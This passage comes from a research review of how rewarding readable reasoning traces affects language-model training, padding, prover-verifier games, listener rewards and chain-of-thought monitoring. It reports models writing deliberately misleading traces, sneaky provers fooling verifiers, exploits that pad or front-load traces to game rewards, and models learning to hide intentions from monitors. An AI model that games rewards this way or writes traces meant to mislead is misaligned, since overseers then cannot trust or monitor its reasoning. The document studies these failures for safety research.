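where $V(s)$ is the chance of reaching that answer from the text so far, $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the chance after adding step $a$. Unlike a forced answer, this lets the model go on reasoning normally, so the input is never out of the ordinary. The price is a very large number of samples, since a long trace can have hundreds of steps.

One trace for a competition geometry problem contained two similar self-checks. In the first, the model wrote that it might have made an error in setting up the problem, which did not change its chance of reaching the final answer. Later, it suggested that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%, because one of those coordinates had the wrong sign. The second check is a little more specific, but it would be hard to guess from the wording that only the second helped.

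Such decisive steps are rare. Du and colleagues call a step consequential if they are confident that it changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. With Qwen3-1.7B and its thinking mode off, only 1.8% of steps qualified. Nearly every response to the harder AIME problems had at least one, and responses to easier problems had fewer.

In another experiment, a model answered moral dilemmas with and without an expert's opinion in the prompt. Without the opinion, 58% of responses contained a consequential step. With it, only 15% did, and the model agreed with the expert 95% of the time. The reasoning in most of those responses apparently made no difference to the verdict, even where the model mentioned the expert.

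Du and colleagues then asked language models to find the consequential steps by reading the text. They scored each judge on how highly it ranked these steps, and compared the score with a noise ceiling, the best score one could expect given the random error in 50 samples. The strongest judge, Qwen3.6-27B, reached one-ninth of the ceiling on held-out problems and one-sixth on problems from a different contest. Models fine-tuned for the task reached about half of the ceiling on traces with wrong answers, but only 10% to 20% on traces with right answers.

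Among correct traces, a readability reward determines which attempt training reinforces, so this is a discouraging result for using any judge that relies on the text alone. These judges had at most 32 billion parameters, and a stronger one might do better, but size made little difference among the fine-tuned models.

A step with an advantage of zero is not necessarily padding. If the model works out the same intermediate result every time, restarting from just before that step changes nothing, because the model will write it again. The line "12 / 3 = 4" in the pen problem would probably have an advantage of zero for this reason, although the answer depends on it. A developer could test such a step by deleting it and making the model answer immediately. If the step was needed, accuracy should fall, unless the remaining text reveals the result.

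The same caution applies to one of the paper's broader findings. With Qwen3-1.7B's thinking mode turned on, 61% of responses had a better-than-even chance of success from the first step onwards, up from 24% with it off. Du and colleagues conclude that these problems were effectively solved before the response began. But each of the 50 attempts included fresh reasoning, so a high chance at the start may only mean that the reasoning usually works.

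### When a model uses its trace and the trace still misleads

A trace that passes the truncation test can still give a false account of how the model reached its answer. Baherwani and colleagues produced an example by rewarding Qwen3-235B for solving grade-school word problems with traces that would lead an untrained copy of the model to the wrong answer. The model learned to state the correct answer early, write "wait" or "however", reason spuriously to a wrong conclusion, and then give the early answer. They concluded that the model used the cue word to find that answer again, while the untrained copy followed the argument to the end.

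Every sentence of such a trace could be clear, so the trace could score well on a readability reward. CIR might also be high, because the model's answer depends on something in the text. Even SR could miss the problem, since it compares the verifier's two answers only with each other, and a verifier that followed the argument might reach the same wrong answer both times. Comparing the verifier's answer with the model's own would reveal the mismatch.

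## What keeps a readability reward from producing padding?

To avoid padding, a developer can start by adjusting the formula that turns a readability score into a reward. More ambitious remedies test whether another model can use the reasoning trace. The most cautious remedy is to measure readability without rewarding it.

### Changing the formula

With a pass mark, a trace gets the full readability reward once its score is good enough, and further improvement adds nothing. The earlier trace of 100 tokens at 2.0 nats each has a perplexity of 7.4, and the policy could pad it with text at 0.3 nats per token until it passes.

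| Perplexity needed to pass | Padding tokens required |
|---|---|
| 6 | 14 |
| 5 | 30 |
| 4 | 57 |
| 3 | 113 |
| 2 | 333 |

A lenient passing threshold for readability still rewards a sentence or two of padding, and a strict one brings back most of the padding. A single threshold also doesn't suit every question equally well, because a sound solution to a hard problem contains more surprising steps and may fail a threshold that a routine solution passes easily.

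When every correct attempt in a GRPO group passes the readability check, the readability term cancels out and stops pushing the policy to change. But if 15 of 16 correct attempts pass, the one that fails gets an advantage of −3.9, regardless of the weight on readability. This can encourage the policy to pad slightly beyond the passing threshold, to reduce the chance of failing.

A target range for perplexity also withholds the reward from text that is too predictable, so repetitive loops get no reward. But perplexity is an average over the whole text, so a few surprising tokens can offset predictable padding. The padded version of the same trace has 300 tokens and a perplexity of 2.4. If the range started at 4, the policy could get back into the range by deleting padding or by adding about 43 tokens of junk at 5 nats each. A developer could require every short stretch of text to fall within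 the range, but then routine algebra would fail for being too predictable and a key idea for being too surprising.

These points about pass marks and ranges follow from the arithmetic, not from training runs. The closest evidence is from the SPAR project's experiments with length targets, where long runs went somewhat better when the reward ignored small misses.

A repetition penalty directly discourages loops, but it has the same faults as the repetition counts used for detection. Combined with a perplexity reward, it would probably push the policy towards using a variety of familiar phrases.

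A KL penalty slows padding, as the earlier formulas showed, but some evidence suggests that a small one does not protect readability. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics, with a reward for right answers and a small KL penalty. Its solutions grew longer as it solved each question in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible, though they still reached the right answer. The run did not reward readability, so it is evidence about drift under a small penalty rather than about padding. A stronger penalty would limit drift more, but it would also limit useful changes.

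A developer could also stop training when a held-out measure of readability begins to fall, since readability often improves before it declines. Kirchner and colleagues note that they could have kept an earlier, more legible and less accurate version of their model, but knew of no principled way to choose when to stop for legibility. Because stopping also ends the training on answers, a developer could instead set the readability weight to zero at the peak and continue. However, any padding the policy has already learned could remain, because the outcome reward doesn't penalize it.

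### Rewarding solutions that a weaker model can check

Kirchner and colleagues' own remedy was to train a large model, the prover, to write solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. This work is now mainly of historical interest, because the models were early and the problems easy, but later methods build on it. The verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Training alternated between two phases:

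1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the current prover and its predecessors.
2. The prover learned to satisfy the verifier in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it earned reward for convincing solutions with right answers, and in the "sneaky" role for convincing solutions with wrong answers.

Each new verifier trained on the tricks that had fooled the last one. In later rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training steps to find a new trick, and its errors became subtler.

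In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues tested readability by giving people 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct. People made nearly twice as many errors after the model was trained on answers alone as they did before training. The helpful prover's solutions remained about as easy to judge as those from before training, but its accuracy rose only half as much as it did with training on answers alone. The researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

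When the verifier was a tenth of its usual size, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose output was hard to read. When the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy was high but legibility was poor. The researchers had not tuned the settings for every size, so some of these differences may be due to the settings rather than the verifier's size.

When the verifier's score was the only reward, the prover eventually learned to fool the verifier, and its accuracy collapsed. Retraining the verifier on those failures generally postponed the next collapse, but a small pilot study with design flaws found no clear improvement in human judgments. Developers could retrain a readability judge in the same way, but they would need examples labelled as padded. Somebody has to decide what counts as padding, whereas a program can label wrong answers automatically.

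One of OpenAI's examples suggests that padding can at least survive training with such a verifier. In the question, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. Before training, the model gave the father's age in two short sentences. After five rounds, it used nine. Three announced the next step ("Now we need to calculate Shawna's father's age"), three repeated facts from the question, two did the arithmetic, and the last repeated the result.

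The repeated facts help a hurried reader check the arithmetic, so only the announcements and the final repetition are clearly padding. The sneaky prover used the same style for wrong answers. If padding is equally common in right and wrong solutions, it gives the verifier no evidence of correctness, which should weaken the prover's incentive to add more. But the reward doesn't encourage the prover to remove it.

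### Separating the solution from the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their method reduced accuracy because the model had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. They proposed letting the model reason freely and training a second model to rewrite the result.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tested this with small, older models. They first trained a solver, Llama-2-7B, on answers alone. They then froze it and trained a translator to keep the solver's answer but rewrite its solution so that a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier could check it.

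| Model | Accuracy on grade-school problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier training | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, and its text generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds, so training for a verifier does not have to lengthen the text. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of separating the solver from the translator, because the ordinary prover had to write its proof without reasoning beforehand. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of the prover's low accuracy. They did not test the translations on people.

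A good translation may be enough for a user who wants to check an answer. It is much less useful for monitoring, because the solver's own trace can still drift and the translator only has to preserve the answer. A translation could leave out a dishonest step and still count as faithful under this definition.

### Rewarding reasoning that other models can continue

Sivakumaran and colleagues keep the reward on the trace itself with a method called Reasoning Execution by Multiple Listeners (REMUL). They cut a model's trace after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines, and three listener models of about 14 billion parameters each continue from every cut to an answer. The original model, called the speaker, earns one point for each of the nine answers that matches its own, whether or not that answer is right. Like the rewards for causal importance and sufficiency, this reward depends on what a reader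 can do with the trace.

A second stage fine-tunes the speaker on correct answers, ignoring the trace tokens. The table shows results for Qwen3-14B as the speaker, averaged here over four reasoning tests.

| Training | Accuracy | Admits using a hint | Reliance on the trace | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.43 | 93.2 |
| Listener reward only | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.48 | 94.7 |
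| Right answers only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.39 | 91.1 |
| Both in one reward | 49.8% | 63.7% | 0.43 | 93.2 |
| REMUL (both stages) | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.46 | 94.1 |

For the hint column, a user's suggested answer was added to the prompt. The column gives the share of questions where the speaker said the hint was the reason for its answer, out of those where the hint changed the answer. Reliance on the trace was measured by cutting the trace short, and it is higher when the speaker needs more of the trace to answer correctly. A model graded legibility using the prompt from Emmons and colleagues, which doesn't penalize verbosity.

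REMUL gained on all four averages, but only slightly. One test has only 120 questions, so its 2-point rise in accuracy amounts to two or three questions. The 3.1-point rise on 3,259 logic puzzles is stronger evidence.

Adding the reward for correct answers to the reward for listener agreement worked badly, though developers usually include a readability reward this way. Sivakumaran and colleagues conclude that the two signals conflict. The weights may partly explain the poor result. In their formula, a right answer was worth 3 points and full agreement from the listeners was worth 9, so a wrong answer that every listener reached could score three times as much as a right answer that none of them reached. A smaller weight on agreement might have worked better.

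Padding at the end of a trace can satisfy listeners too. Suppose a trace has 20 lines and a listener can work out the answer only after line 12. The cuts fall after lines 5, 10 and 15, so only the last one leaves the listener enough reasoning, and the speaker can count on 3 points. If the speaker adds 28 lines of restatement at the end, the cuts fall after lines 12, 24 and 36, and the speaker can count on all 9 points. Padding at the start has the opposite effect, as in the truncation tests.

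Stating the answer in the first line is an even easier exploit, as it is with transfer utility. A developer could block both exploits by cutting the trace after fixed numbers of tokens and removing any early statement of the answer. Listeners that can solve a question unaided are harder to deal with, because they will agree with a right answer whatever the trace contains. A speaker can also gain by giving the answer the listeners were likely to reach anyway, which might explain some of the accuracy lost with the listener reward alone.

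These exploits did not become dominant in the experiment. After REMUL, the speaker's traces were 1% to 8% shorter on three of the four tests and 2.6% longer on the other. Training covered only 1,250 questions, three times each, so it may have ended before the speaker learned the exploits. Using different kinds of listener seems to help. When all three listeners were the same type of model as the speaker, accuracy on the two tests examined stayed about the same, but most of the gain in acknowledging hints disappeared. When one listener was chosen at random each time, accuracy on both tests fell below its starting point.

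### Measuring readability without rewarding it

The most cautious remedy is to grade traces for readability but keep the grades out of training. If the grades then fall, the developer learns that the traces have become less readable. A policy trained on the grades could keep them high even as its reasoning became less useful.

Baker and colleagues (2025), cited in Davies and Bearman's *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), also warn that training pressure on a trace can teach a model to hide its intentions while it keeps misbehaving. The risk may be smaller with a reward for clear prose, which doesn't target any particular intention, but it still gives the model a reason to write for a reader. Kirchner and colleagues likewise thought a separate translator might be safer than training the trace to be legible.

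OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra could complete many more tasks without a reasoning trace than earlier models could, and had substantially more control over what its trace contains. A model with both abilities should be better able to write a polished trace that plays no part in producing its answer. OpenAI did not say that a readability reward had caused either change.

Davies and Bearman audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose about legibility, using documents up to October 2026. All three companies report some evidence, but they define and test legibility differently, and Davies and Bearman rate each disclosure as partial. They recommend reporting the average grade, from 0 to 4, given by a language model that developers have checked against human ratings. Google DeepMind comes closest to this measure. It describes the traces of Gemini 4 Argon as legible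 and informative, but also says that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessors.

Such a grade could stay high while padding grew, as with the octagon traces. Readers would also need to know whether the developer had trained on the grade. Davies and Bearman considered asking developers to disclose the training pressure they put on traces, and gave this option the highest mark for informativeness. They left it out of their recommendations because outsiders cannot verify it and the details are commercially sensitive. If a developer says that its automated graders never see the trace, readers currently have to trust that claim. Davies and Bearman recommend a further audit with deeper access, by evaluators working inside the companies or by an independent verification body.

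### Do traces drift if nothing rewards them?

Leaving traces alone is a problem if they become unreadable without a readability reward. Kirchner and colleagues saw this happen in their run that rewarded only answers. More recently, OpenAI published a report on misbehaving agents with plain-language interpretations beside the agents' own reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled with the original, as Davies and Bearman say.

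Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, make the most formal case that this is a general problem. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as a check of the final answer.) They define a model's language drift as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(z,y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(z,y\mid x)\big)\right],$$

where $x$ is a question, $z$ a trace and $y$ an answer. $P$ is the distribution of traces and answers that people would write, and $\pi$ is the model's. Nobody can calculate $P$, but the proofs only require that it exists and gives every possible text some probability.

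Sullivan and Koller prove three theorems:

- Training on outcomes sets no upper limit on drift, because a model can keep its reward while its traces move arbitrarily far from human writing.
- Fine-tuning on example traces does set a finite limit, because the model has to keep giving those examples some probability.
- For any cap on drift, some looser cap allows a higher expected reward.

The first theorem shows only that drift can happen. The third is the one that threatens readability rewards, since it seems to imply that readable reasoning must cost accuracy. But the measure covers the answer as well as the trace, and the KL divergence splits into a part for each:

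$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(z\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(z\mid x)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(y\mid x,z)\,\|\,\pi(y\mid x,z)\big)\right].$$

Suppose that a model writes exactly the traces that people write, so the first part is zero. Suppose also that people answer correctly 90% of the time whatever the trace, and all the wrong answers are the same. The model's drift then depends only on its accuracy:

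| Model's accuracy | Drift (nats) |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.14 |
| 99.99% | 0.60 |
| 99.9999% | 1.06 |

A cap of 0.60 nats would limit the model to 99.99% accuracy, even though no trace has changed. Drift grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%, because the model has stopped making a mistake that people make. If the cap applied only to the first part, the model could keep its human traces and get arbitrarily close to perfect accuracy. The theorem therefore does not show that readable traces limit reward.

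Sullivan and Koller anticipate this objection and reply that on a problem too hard for people, human traces mostly lead to wrong answers. If a model wrote those traces and then gave the right answer, it would be using the words in a new sense, which they count as drift. That would be a real failure that a readability reward could not detect, because the text would look normal. But the model could also write, in plain English, correct reasoning that people rarely think of. Their measure would count this as drift too, because the model would no longer be repeating people's mistakes.

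They also acknowledge that they have not tested the third theorem experimentally, and that it doesn't show how much a given cap would reduce the reward. The small drop in R1's performance under DeepSeek's language reward is consistent with the theorem, as they point out, but could have other causes.

Their experiments address the other two theorems. They trained three small base models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, using either reinforcement learning with a reward for right answers or fine-tuning on worked solutions. They ran each combination of model and method five times. Three other small models then read growing portions of each trace, without the question, and guessed the trained model's answer. In the last two columns, a negative number means the traces from reinforcement learning were harder to follow than those from fine-tuning.

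| Model | Accuracy, reinforcement learning | Accuracy, fine-tuning | Difference in legibility, best versions | Difference in legibility, similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Sullivan and Koller think drift appears when a model has to learn something new. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer, while Llama and Gemma started with almost no correct answers. Runs of the same model also drifted in different directions, since the Llama and Gemma models trained by reinforcement learning were worse at following each other's traces than the fine-tuned ones were. If this holds for larger models, another run of the same model may not be a reliable monitor.

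The pattern fits their explanation, but it comes from one model that didn't drift and two that did. The legibility test also favors traces that restate the question, because the readers never see the question. A terse but correct trace could therefore count as drift, and some padding would improve the score. In one example of drift, a Llama model confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it, which might be a weak model's mistake.

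If the explanation is right, a readability reward should be most needed on problems that are new to the model. Its traces on those problems are also most likely to contain surprising steps, which a perplexity reward would penalize. An alternative that doesn't score the trace is fine-tuning on readable examples, and even a few examples made traces more usable in the earlier experiments on sufficiency. The second theorem partly supports this approach, but its limit applies only while the model is learning from examples, and later reinforcement learning could remove that limit.
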